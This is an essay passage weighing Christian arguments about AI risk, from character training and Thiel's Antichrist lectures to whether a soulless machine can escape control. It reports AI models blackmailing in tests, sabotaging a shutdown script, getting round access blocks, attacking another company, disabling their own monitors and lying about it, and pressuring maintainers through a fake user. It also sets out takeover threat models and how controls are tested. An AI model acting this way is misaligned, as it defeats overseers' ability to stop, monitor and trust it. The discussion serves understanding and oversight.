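In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AI characters who behaved well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories described the characters' reasons and feelings as well as their actions, and many were about difficult conversations. Churches have used the lives of the saints in a similar way. The result gives some support to the Christian Transhumanists' belief that a machine could learn from examples of good character. However, the researchers did not test Christian examples, and they suspect that any stories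 about kind and ethical AIs might work.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that background teaching matters. They trained models on documents discussing a specification of how an AI should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Models that had studied different specifications could adopt different values from the same examples. Similarly, two children may draw different lessons from the same punishment if one has learned to think of it as justice and the other as bad luck.

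Paul complains in Romans that he does not do the good he wants to do, and Augustine thought everyone was divided in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether AI models have a similar problem, reciting their constitution without acting on it. They found that models which remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. This does not prove that the knowledge caused the good conduct, because some models had simply had more training in both. The researchers also found that a model answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, because it had learned to describe a character without fully adopting it.

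The researchers acknowledge that their experiments used older and mostly smaller models, and that their tests cannot rule out bad behaviour in situations they did not think of. Better examples would not stop a model from learning to cheat if a later stage of training rewarded cheating. They write that aligning superintelligent AI is still unsolved.

Seven months later, in December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He mentions real incidents in which AI systems attacked other people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, since some methods can generalise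 well even if training as a whole often does not. But Lindsey had seen newer models and a wider range of failures, so his judgment is the better guide to the systems of late 2026.

Molhoek describes virtues as stable dispositions. By that standard, training that changes behaviour only in narrow contexts has not produced even the outward part of virtue, whether or not machines have selves. It is also becoming harder to tell whether training has worked. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A novice master in a monastery has many years to judge a young monk's character from what he says and does, but developers have to judge a model within months, and they see less of how it reaches its decisions than they used to.

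## Christian arguments against the alarm

Some Christians think no model will ever escape its makers' control. If they are right, the difficulty of judging a model's character matters little. Others object to the fear itself, whatever the machines turn out to do. They think that fearful people forget God governs history, that the fear is a disguised religion, or that it will lead people to submit to a tyrant.

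### Gradual progress under human direction

Reasons to Believe, an American organisation that uses science to argue for Christianity, makes the technical argument in its article *Aliens, AI, and God* (2024). The article relies on a December 2023 post by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Meta. LeCun expected superhuman AI to arrive gradually. Engineers would first build machines that learn how the world works, as baby animals do, and that pursue objectives within guardrails. The earliest would be barely smarter than a mouse. Engineers would then scale them up to the level of a dog or a crow, adjusting the guardrails to keep them safe. One day people would notice that the machines were smarter than they were in almost every domain but still "under our control". The article itself concludes that people may misuse AI but "the chances of AI going rogue are slim".

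AI could become safe in roughly the way aircraft did. Engineers learned from the crashes of small, slow planes long before anyone built a large airliner. If AI also improves step by step, dangerous tendencies should show up first in systems too weak to do much damage, and engineers can correct them before going further.

But LeCun was describing the order in which he thought engineers should work, and the companies did not follow it. They built their most capable systems from language models, a method LeCun considers a "dead end", according to *Superintelligence May Be Smart, but it Will Never Be Divine* (Spencer, 2025). His reassurance was about machines of a different design, so it doesn't apply to current ones.

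The article has also dated badly. Its claim in January 2024 that each AI system could do only one task was already hard to reconcile with ChatGPT, and is plainly untrue of the general-purpose models of late 2026. Early warnings did arrive, as the argument predicts, including the real attacks and cover-ups that Lindsey mentioned. But warnings help only if developers slow down in response. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed him. Their statements suggest they do not think the step-by-step correction LeCun described is keeping pace.

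James Spencer, an evangelical theologian, gave a newer version of the argument in November 2025. He thought superintelligence might be "more science fiction than actual science", because companies were getting smaller gains from training on ever more text. He also argued, without relying on any forecast, that even a superintelligence would be small beside God, who had to come down to see the tower that the people of Babel built to reach the heavens. He added that a superintelligence could not be wise without the fear of the Lord.

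A Christian can accept all of that and still fear the machine, because it would not have to rival God to overpower a government. In Genesis, God takes the Tower of Babel seriously. He says that nothing the builders plan will now be impossible for them, and he scatters them.

### Providence and extinction

In the last article of the 2019 evangelical statement on AI, as quoted in Christianity Today, the signatories say they do not fear the future because God is omniscient and "nothing we create will be able to thwart His redemptive plan for creation". They add that nothing people make will supplant humanity as God's image-bearers. The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage* quotes another line of the statement, that Christians "must not fear the future".

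Article 12 doesn't mention extinction. In Christian belief, God's plan ends with the resurrection of the dead and a new creation, and God could raise the dead just as easily if the human race had died out. On this reading, Article 12 rules out only final defeat, which leaves extinction possible.

There is some biblical support for a stronger reading, that humanity will not die out before Christ returns. In Matthew 24, Jesus describes suffering so severe that nobody would survive if God did not cut it short, and he promises that God will. Paul writes to the Thessalonians as though some believers will still be alive when Christ returns. Christians who take these passages as predictions have a real reason to accept the stronger reading.

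Even so, the passages are compatible with a disaster that kills nine people in ten, or with the survivors living for centuries under machines they cannot switch off. They also leave open how God will prevent the worst. In Acts 27 Paul, a prisoner on a ship in a storm, tells everyone aboard that an angel has promised none of them will die. When the sailors try to slip away in the ship's boat, he warns the soldiers that they cannot be saved unless the sailors stay. Paul believed the promise and still thought the ship needed its crew. God might likewise keep humanity alive through engineers who take the danger seriously. Doing nothing because God has promised to help would be like jumping off the temple roof so that angels could catch you, which Jesus refused to do.

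The people behind the statement did not treat it as a reason to relax, and said they wanted the church to engage with AI before it caused problems. Russell Moore, who led the Southern Baptist agency that released it, said no issues kept him awake at night like those surrounding technology and AI.

Christians had already had this argument over nuclear weapons. In 1958 Geoffrey Fisher, the Archbishop of Canterbury, said that for all he knew it was within God's providence that the human race should destroy itself with them. He pointed out that Scripture never promised that humanity would last for ever. Fisher therefore trusted providence without thinking it ruled out extinction. Some American preachers, including Jerry Falwell, taught that God would take believers up to heaven before the worst happened. The American Catholic bishops were more alarmed, writing in 1983 that theirs was the first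 generation since Genesis with the power to virtually destroy God's creation, and concluding that they had a duty to speak out.

Gordon Kaufman, a Mennonite theologian at Harvard, went further than any of them, arguing in the 1980s that the traditional belief in providence had itself become dangerous because people who expect God to prevent a nuclear war have less reason to prevent it themselves. The bishops kept that belief and still worked against nuclear war, which suggests that Kaufman was wrong to think it had to make people passive. But he was right that it can, and citing Article 12 as a reason to ignore AI risk is an example of what he feared.

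### Is the fear a secular apocalypse?

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by AI enthusiasts such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found that in both, people who feel out of place in a world divided between good and bad look forward to a new world, where they will live in perfected bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the perfected body might be a computer running a copy of someone's mind.

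Geraci was writing mainly about hope, but a critic of the alarm can easily extend his comparison to the fear of judgment. In this version, superintelligence is a god whose thoughts nobody can follow, its arrival is the day of judgment, and a small group who have read the signs urge everyone else to repent. The closest match is "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment that a user posted in 2010 on LessWrong, a website where people discuss AI risk. In it, a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist and did nothing to help create it. The anthropologist Beth Singler later compared the idea with Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the stakes are infinite.

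Some evangelicals extend the comparison to other fears. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* describes the climate activist Greta Thunberg as a kind of doomsday prophetess and calls AI "the monster of the moment", following earlier fears of pandemic research and nuclear technology.

The argument that the alarm is a secular apocalypse story has some merit. People seem to have a lasting appetite for stories about the end of the world, and such stories have a poor record as predictions. The followers of William Miller, a Baptist preacher, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and he did not. When a new prediction has the same outline, it is reasonable to suspect that people wanted the story first and found evidence for it later. A Christian might add that the secular version is crueller than the original, because in it superintelligence is a god that judges people and never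 forgives them.

However, a belief's resemblance to a religious story helps explain why people find it gripping more than it shows whether the belief is true. A doctor who warns a smoker to change his ways before it is too late follows the pattern of a sermon on repentance, but the smoker may still have cancer. J. Robert Oppenheimer named the first atomic test Trinity and later said it had reminded him of a line from Hindu scripture, but the bomb worked regardless of these religious associations. To show that fear of superintelligence is mistaken, a critic has to find a fault in the arguments for it, such as the claim that a capable planner would have reason to disable its off switch.

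The record of failed prophecies is some evidence against the alarm, but weaker evidence than it seems. Miller calculated his date from the Book of Daniel, whereas researchers can test parts of the argument about AI on actual systems. The record also could not include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down. Christians have a further reason to be careful here, because they expect a last judgment themselves and cannot dismiss the alarm for resembling that belief without also casting doubt on the belief.

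### Peter Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks fear of superintelligence may do more harm than superintelligence itself. He gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025 and took the series to Paris, Rome and Nashville in 2026. The public knows the lectures mostly from leaked recordings. He had already set out the main argument in the Hoover Institution interview *Part II* (2024).

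The word "antichrist" occurs in the Bible only in the letters of John, which say that many antichrists have already come. Later Christians combined these antichrists with Paul's "man of lawlessness" and the beast in Revelation into a single tyrant who takes Christ's place at the end of history. Thiel is unsure whether the Antichrist will be a person or a system. He begins with two stories from the early twentieth century, by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson, in which a charismatic leader wins power over the world. Neither author explains how the leader does this, except that he has a hypnotic effect on crowds. Thiel calls this a "plot hole" and thinks events since 1945 have supplied the missing explanation.

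Nuclear weapons made people afraid that humanity would destroy itself, and AI has given them another reason to fear this. Thiel argues that nobody could be sure of stopping a dangerous technology everywhere without power over everyone. He takes this premise from an opponent, Nick Bostrom, who has argued that a world with sufficiently dangerous technology might need effective global government. With AI, Thiel says, the authorities would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". People would reject such a state in ordinary times but might accept it if they were frightened enough. Once it existed, no rival could check it and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. In Thiel's account, the Antichrist would therefore come to power "by talking about Armageddon all the time".

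Thiel says people should worry about both catastrophe and world government, but more about world government, because hardly anyone does. He does not say that AI is safe, but he thinks it is more dangerous to stop developing risky technologies than to go on, since people in an economy without growth fight over what there is and turn to autocrats. *EA as Antichrist*, a reconstruction of his argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds a premise he needs here, that AI is the only likely source of technological growth in the near future.

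Thiel supports all this with the Bible in the interview, in his San Francisco lectures, which Reason described in *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), and in *The Pope and the Antichrist*, a July 2026 essay he wrote with Sam Wolfe for First Things.

| Passage | What it describes | How Thiel uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Thessalonians 5:3 | Destruction comes suddenly while people are saying "peace and safety" | "Peace and safety" is the Antichrist's slogan |
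| Matthew 24:6 | Jesus tells his disciples not to be troubled by wars and rumours of wars | The Antichrist will gain power by keeping people troubled |
| 2 Thessalonians 2:6–7 | A restrainer (in Greek, *katechon*) holds back the lawless one | The United States is the natural restrainer, but could also become the centre of a world state |
| Revelation 13:16–17 | Nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast | Tax treaties, sanctions and the monitoring of payments point toward such a system |
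| 2 Peter 3:3–4 | In the last days, scoffers mock the promise that Christ will return | The silence about the Antichrist may be a sign that he is near |

In San Francisco, Thiel called the modern Antichrist "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Bostrom, Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wants AI development halted, as the Antichrist's "legionnaires". Pope Leo has said that experts' fears about AI are not "fake news". Tuddenham reports that in Nashville, Thiel accused him of taking up AI to distract people from the Catholic Church's child abuse scandals.

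The July essay mentions AI only once and is mainly about Pope Benedict XVI. Thiel and Wolfe think Benedict believed he was living in the end times and suspected the liberal theologian Hans Küng of being the Antichrist. The first claim has some support, since Benedict wrote in 2015 that the power of the Antichrist was expanding, but the second is based on hints. Letters from Leo's *Peter Thiel Accuses Benedict XVI's Longtime Friend of Being the Antichrist* objects that the essay treats Benedict's silences as confirmation, and points out that Benedict met with Küng for four hours in 2005 and praised his work on a global ethic.

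### What Catholics and Protestants reply

The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro, an official in the Vatican's department for culture and education, gives a detailed answer in an interview with Gressani (2026), *Pourquoi l'Église de Léon XIV dit non*. He starts with the verse about peace and safety. Paul was writing to Christians who wanted to know when Christ would return, and he warned them against the complacency of people who think they have secured their own future. Spadaro says Paul was criticizing that illusion, not peace itself. If Spadaro is right, the verse applies at least as well to an investor who trusts in technology as to a diplomat who trusts in treaties.

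Spadaro also objects that nothing can count as evidence against Thiel's scheme. Under it, anyone who asks for regulation or international cooperation is using the Antichrist's vocabulary, so every objection becomes further evidence for the scheme. He compares this to asking a man whether he has stopped beating his wife. But he grants that Thiel has noticed a real problem, which is that peace can hide injustice. His example is the Yalta agreement of 1945, which he says brought stability to Europe by sacrificing the freedom of half the continent.

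Other Catholics have given shorter answers. James Martin, also a Jesuit, said in The Advocate's *'Agent of chaos' Peter Thiel is lecturing on the Antichrist* that people should ignore all such speculation, since Jesus taught that only the Father knows when the end will come. Thiel, however, claims to be asking about the century, not the day or the hour. Paolo Benanti called Thiel a heretic in an essay with a subtitle about whether he should be burned at the stake. Patheos' *Peter Thiel's Political & Theological Vision* (2026) is unsure whether the subtitle was a joke. Spadaro explains the charge of heresy by saying that Thiel takes one fragment of Christian truth and makes it absolute. Even if that is heresy, frightened people might still accept a tyrant.

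The Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver attacks the idea of the restrainer, or katechon. According to Farrow's *Corrupting the Katechon*, Palaver introduced Thiel to the ideas of Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party and wrote about the katechon. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025), Palaver traces the idea to archaic religion rather than Christianity. He thinks sincere Christian faith and practice can restrain evil without an empire to protect them, a view he finds in René Girard, who taught Thiel at Stanford. Thiel has said that Mother Teresa was a greater saint than the emperor Constantine, but that he still prefers Constantine's kind of Christianity. This disagreement is much older than AI, and evidence about AI will not settle it.

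Among Protestants, Leonardo De Chirico, writing in Evangelicals Now's *The Antichrist?* (2026), thinks that Thiel would resist the Antichrist by setting up an order based on "the law of the strongest". Smiley (2026), in the Baptist News Global article *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, finds that Thiel largely fits his own description of the Antichrist, because he is enormously rich, his technology helps states watch their citizens, and he believes he understands what will save civilisation. Several critics add that Thiel's theology suits his business. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, notes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Spadaro makes the same point about Palantir, though he allows that Thiel may be sincere. The match between Thiel's theology and his business interests is a good reason to check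 his premises, but it doesn't refute them, just as a resemblance to religion doesn't refute the fear of AI.

*A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse*, a Christian reply in Blaze Media, makes a better objection. Someone who wanted to outdo Christ would surely want the most powerful tools available, so he would have little reason to stop people from inventing more. Thiel could answer that a tyrant would forbid advanced AI to everyone else and keep it for himself. That is plausible, but then the danger is that one ruler has AI nobody can match, which opponents of an AI race also fear.

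Solovyov's story also gives Thiel little support. As Lichtenberg retells it, the Antichrist calls a council and offers each branch of Christianity what it has always wanted, including a restored papacy for the Catholics and a biblical institute for the Protestants. Most of them accept. An old Orthodox monk then asks the Antichrist what he believes about Christ, and he cannot answer. Solovyov's test for the Antichrist is whether he will acknowledge Christ, and that test doesn't apply to a treaty on AI.

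The political part of Thiel's argument is the hardest to dismiss, and it does not depend on prophecy. Benanti himself has said that AI is less visible than nuclear weapons, so a ban might require more intrusive inspection than any earlier treaty. But inspection falls far short of a world state. Governments have let international inspectors into their nuclear plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty since the 1970s and still govern themselves. Catholic leaders who want international rules for AI are asking for something closer to that arrangement than to a world state.

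Thiel's premise about growth is weaker. Accepting more risk for more growth makes sense when people can recover from the losses, but they can't recover from extinction. He quotes Lord Acton's warning that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and fears a government with "no outside left". A company or country that controlled the only superintelligence might also have that kind of power, even if no one had signed a treaty.

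## Can a machine without a soul escape human control?

A ruler who wanted to use a superintelligence to gain absolute power would first have to keep it under control. Some Christians have thought this would be easy because a machine has no soul. In December 2014, after the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race, a writer for the Catholic site Aleteia (2014) told readers to "take heart". The writer objected that Hawking's idea of intelligence was too narrow because it left out God's grace and the soul, the source of human consciousness and freedom.

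National Catholic Register's *AI Has No Soul — and Never Will* quotes the view that AI has "no inner will, or drive, or desire", and concludes that it "remains a tool, and we remain its users". The article warns against letting machines take over the work of teachers and judges, but a reader could still easily infer that something with no drive of its own will never escape its users' control.

### The missing premise

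Written out in full, the inference is:

1. AI has no soul, and therefore no will and no understanding.
2. Nothing can escape control unless it has a will.
3. Therefore AI cannot escape control.

People who reason this way usually leave unstated the second step, that something without a will cannot escape control. That step is false, since gas escapes from a cracked pipe without wanting anything. Whether people can correct, stop or redirect an AI system depends on what they and the system can do, not on whether the system has a will.

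The Vatican's account of machine intelligence in *Antiqua et Nova* does not support a version of the argument based on understanding, in which a machine that understands nothing will always be too stupid to get past people who do. That is a claim about ability, and the document grants that AI can suggest solutions its programmers did not anticipate.

Recent progress also counts against the repaired argument. In November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano cited a test made up of jobs that take freelancers about ten hours. In a year, the share that AI systems could do acceptably had risen from under 2% to about 40%, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Even if these systems lack understanding, they have learned to do more of this work.

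### What a badly specified goal can do

The secular argument for loss of control requires only a competent system and a goal that leaves out something people care about. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a small example that OpenAI published in September 2026. A user asked an unreleased model for the names and ID numbers of lakes larger than 5,000,000 square metres. The model found the correct answer by running code, but the instructions also required a citation from the web, and the model had no web page to cite for an answer it had computed itself. Without asking the user, it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that.

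The user presumably wanted a citation to check the answer against an independent source. The instructions didn't state that purpose, so the model could follow them literally while defeating the purpose. A less capable model would probably have left the citation out. This one was capable enough to find a way, and so did something nobody had authorised. Its behaviour can be explained without assuming that it wanted freedom or anything else.

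No one lost control of the model that looked up lakes, but the same pattern could lead to a loss of control if the obstacle were more important than a missing web page. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case in which a government website's access control blocked an OpenAI model's request for data. The model got round the block and downloaded 24 years of records on hospital beds. In a future case, the obstacle could be a person who is about to stop the job. A model with a badly specified goal would then have the same reason to get round that person as the coffee-fetching machine had to disable its off switch.

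Developers can reply that they will specify goals better and train models to ask before acting. They may succeed, but that is an engineering question, and knowing that the machine has no soul does not help answer it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have argued that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This would be closer to passive loss of control, because the system would not have to disobey anyone. Altman and Brockman therefore want common limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities.

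### A tool that nobody can control

Christians who believe that AI is a soulless tool can accept all of this if they give up the second step. Fire is a tool and has no will, so a forest fire cannot rebel, but firefighters who cannot put it out have still lost control of it.

In Exodus, a person who starts a fire that spreads and burns a neighbour's grain has to pay for the loss. Unlike the law on the goring ox, this law applies regardless of what the person knew beforehand. So people can admit that a tool has escaped human control without excusing whoever released it.

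Pope Leo XIV argues in *Magnifica Humanitas* that some autonomous weapons are slipping beyond meaningful human control, according to Ahmed's *Pope Leo XIV says humanity needs to disarm AI*. He also holds that these weapons have no conscience, and the two beliefs are consistent. Benanti holds both as well. The argument that machines are safe because they have no soul is therefore a popular one rather than Catholic teaching.

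Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, instead compares AI to a genie or a golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, which "will do what we ask it to do". Peters quotes this passage in *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity*. Green worries that people are sinful and will ask for terrible things on an ever larger scale. That is a serious danger, but the model that cited its own file shows a second one, because its user asked for nothing terrible.

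Fire is an imperfect comparison because it does not try one gap in a firebreak and then another. Some AI agents did almost exactly that in 2026. Bacteria are a closer comparison, since they become resistant to antibiotics without intending to, yet doctors have to plan as if they faced an opponent. Christians who hold the tool view can likewise call an AI's escape a fault and not a sin, but to prevent it, engineers need the kind of precautions they would take against a burglar.

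### Does refusing to shut down suggest a self?

Ted Peters has wondered whether AI is becoming something more than a tool. In *Will AI Develop Selfhood and Disobedience?*, he responds to a June 2025 Wall Street Journal article about tests by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 model a script that would shut it off. In 79 of 100 trials, the model edited the script so that the shutdown command no longer worked. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100 trials.

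Peters asked whether an ego might be emerging, ready to declare independence from its creator as Adam and Eve did. The newspaper had encouraged this reading by writing that the model "rewrote its own code", although the model had changed the shutdown script rather than itself.

Peters put the question to Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian and computer scientist. She replied that the model had changed the script because its training had somehow made this advantageous. In her view, there can be no self without a body, and people can copy an AI but not a self. Peters wrote that he was no longer worried, but in his Patheos column in November 2025 he again called the refusal "the first sign of an emergent AI self or ego".

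Palisade's explanation was close to Herzfeld's. The models were solving easy maths problems when the shutdown warning came, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*. Palisade suggested that developers who train models on maths and coding may reward them more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions exactly. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models in the same experiment all obeyed the explicit instruction.

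The numbers fit this reading better than Peters's. One sentence in the instructions reduced the interference from 79% to 7%, as one would expect if the model was mostly trying to do the task as set and the sentence had changed the task. A creature that feared for its life would probably have been harder to persuade. But Palisade offered its explanation as a hypothesis, and the instruction did not always work.

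Herzfeld's reply also has a gap. Upbringing explains much of what people do, but nobody concludes that people have no selves. Training can therefore explain the model's behaviour without showing that the model has no self, and Herzfeld has to rely on her argument about the body for that conclusion. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a small model chose between continuing and stopping in invented scenarios. The paper states that a choice to continue does not demonstrate any motive or intention of self-preservation, which is more careful than either attributing such a motive to the model or ruling one out.

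Some newer evidence seems to support Peters, but it more likely shows a model imitating text it learned from. An unreleased OpenAI model, which wrote notes to itself so that it could continue long tasks, described itself in them as "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots". It was to feel "no obligation to be subservient", as Martin (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes the notes as "jailbreak-like". A jailbreak is a text that people write to trick a chatbot into dropping its rules, and a model can learn from the many examples online. Even an imitated instruction to ignore the rules could still lead a model to ignore them.

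Training explains some cases better than others. Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks that automated graders had rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating successfully. However, IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the scoring system correctly penalised the behaviour in a September 2026 incident. Earlier training may have left a habit that the penalty had not yet removed, but the cause makes little difference to the person trying to switch the system off.

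### The incidents of 2026 and the plug

Herzfeld gave Peters one more reason not to worry: "we can always pull the plug." She thinks AI will be at people's mercy until it can run on sunshine or another renewable source. By the end of 2026 there was some evidence about how well pulling the plug works.

By October, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved. Forlini reports that most of them happened in May or June, and that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In the best-known incident, in July, agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Martin, OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it weeks later. A developer cannot shut down a misbehaving agent if it does not know about the misbehaviour. Anthropic also disclosed the same month that its models had hacked into three organisations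 during testing.

In October, two OpenAI agents interfered with their own monitoring. One switched off alerts to OpenAI's security team because it had been instructed not to send messages. The other removed its own monitor while copying the design of another program, then told the user that it had not. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no "satisfying explanation", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

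In September, an AI agent that was supposed to work offline used a gap in its restrictions to contact an outside chatbot for help with its task. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic stop failed and staff ended the run by hand, but only two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when the company resumed, it cut the models off from the internet during training.

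OpenAI has since made its research jobs easier to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and that refuses all requests if the system itself breaks down. This is evidence for Herzfeld's view, but the system covers only OpenAI's own research computers, and it works only after a person or a monitor has decided that something is wrong. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on isolation. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission.

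Two of Herzfeld's other remarks make the option of unplugging an AI less reassuring. She expects AI to become good at manipulating some people into doing its bidding, and those people might be the ones able to unplug it. She also points out that AI can be copied. That may show that it is not a self, but it also means that unplugging one machine would not stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

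### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). His lecture defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military (Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). This definition does not mention consciousness. He traces the danger to training that rewards models for high scores, which they can get without helping anyone.

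A risk can be "high" even if it is less likely than not. Infobae reports that in September Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, and called these personal judgments. He later said in Toronto that any number would be subjective, but that the chance would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as fast as they could. He may have become more worried in between, but even a 15% chance would be high, just as it would be for a dam bursting.

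In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano's argument starts from incidents that he says did "very small-scale harms". According to Wiblin, Christiano thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but with two main things missing: the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely.

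The first of these has appeared elsewhere. Christiano described a British government safety test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When the software's maintainers resisted, the agent set up a second agent to pose as a user and press them to accept the code. None of the published incidents shows the second, an ambition to rule. Christiano's step from cheating at tasks to seizing power is therefore still a forecast, though he has studied the problem for many years and knows the evidence well.

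### What would settle the question

Christians who call AI a tool may be describing what it is or how people relate to it in practice. Evidence about how AI behaves does not refute the first kind of claim, that AI is an artefact with no soul. Catholics do not base that claim on AI behaving well, so bad behaviour gives them no reason to abandon it. They could consistently say that a machine that took over the world was still a machine without a soul.

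Taken as a description of practice, the claim means that AI does what people use it for. The incidents already count against this, at least as a claim about every case. When the agent switched off security alerts in October, nobody was using it for that. So the National Catholic Register could be right that AI "remains a tool" but wrong that "we remain its users".

Whether behaviour can test the denial that AI has a "drive" depends on what the word means. If it means an inner longing, no record of a system's behaviour could show whether the system has one. If it means only that a system keeps pursuing a result when something blocks it, some agents plainly have one, and OpenAI called the model that took the hospital records "highly persistent". Peters defines a self as something that generates its own goals, so it could be evidence for his suggestion if a system pursued the same unrequested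 goal through many unrelated tasks.

Researchers can make progress on the practical question without settling any of this. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI does not know whether the agents in October were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring. OpenAI could test this by giving agents tasks in which no instruction could excuse removing a monitor and removing it would not help. If they removed it anyway, overzealousness would be a poor explanation. Palisade's test could be extended in a similar way by ordering the shutdown after the last maths problem. A model that interferes only to finish its work should then allow the shutdown.

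The most direct test is to have the strongest models try to defeat the controls while people watch. OpenAI already tests its controls on internet access this way, and after the July attack its agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a connection. The belief that AI will stay a tool in practice would deserve more confidence if more capable models kept failing such tests and outsiders could check the results, and less if models succeeded more often as they improved. A good result would apply only to the models and controls tested, so researchers would have to repeat the test for every more capable model. They also could not be sure that a model behaves the same way when it can tell it is being tested.

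## Can AI damage what makes humans moral beings?

Safety tests measure an AI system's behavior, so a system could pass all of them and shut down whenever told to while the people who relied on it grew worse at telling right from wrong, or stopped caring about the difference. Among Christians who fear this, some say people could lose their dignity and some say AI could obscure it. Others think people would keep their full dignity but let their moral capacities weaken from disuse.

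### Dignity, and what people do with it

*Dignitas Infinita* (2024), from the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, distinguishes four kinds of dignity. Ontological dignity is the worth people have because they exist and God loves them. Moral dignity depends on how they use their freedom, social dignity on their living conditions, and existential dignity on whether they can live with some peace and hope. A torturer can lose his moral dignity but still has as much ontological dignity as his victim.

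On this account, AI cannot take away anyone's basic worth. The officials use a classical definition of a person as an individual with a rational nature. A man in a coma has that nature even though he cannot reason, and so would someone who let a machine do all his thinking. Ladas (2025) also writes, in *Orthodox Christian Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, that AI can neither acquire nor take away the dignity God gives people.

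Protestant teaching is less uniform. Martin Luther taught that humanity lost the image of God at the Fall, and John Calvin thought that some of it remained but was badly deformed. But in Genesis 9, long after the Fall, God forbids murder because he made human beings in his image, and Protestants often cite that passage to defend the worth of every person.

It is less clear whether anything can obscure dignity. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith writes in one paragraph that ontological dignity "can never be obscured" and in a later one that sin can "wound and obscure" human dignity. Both statements can be true if sin hides a person's worth without reducing it. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, compared the image of God in a sinner to the lost coin in Jesus's parable, which still carries the king's head under the dirt.

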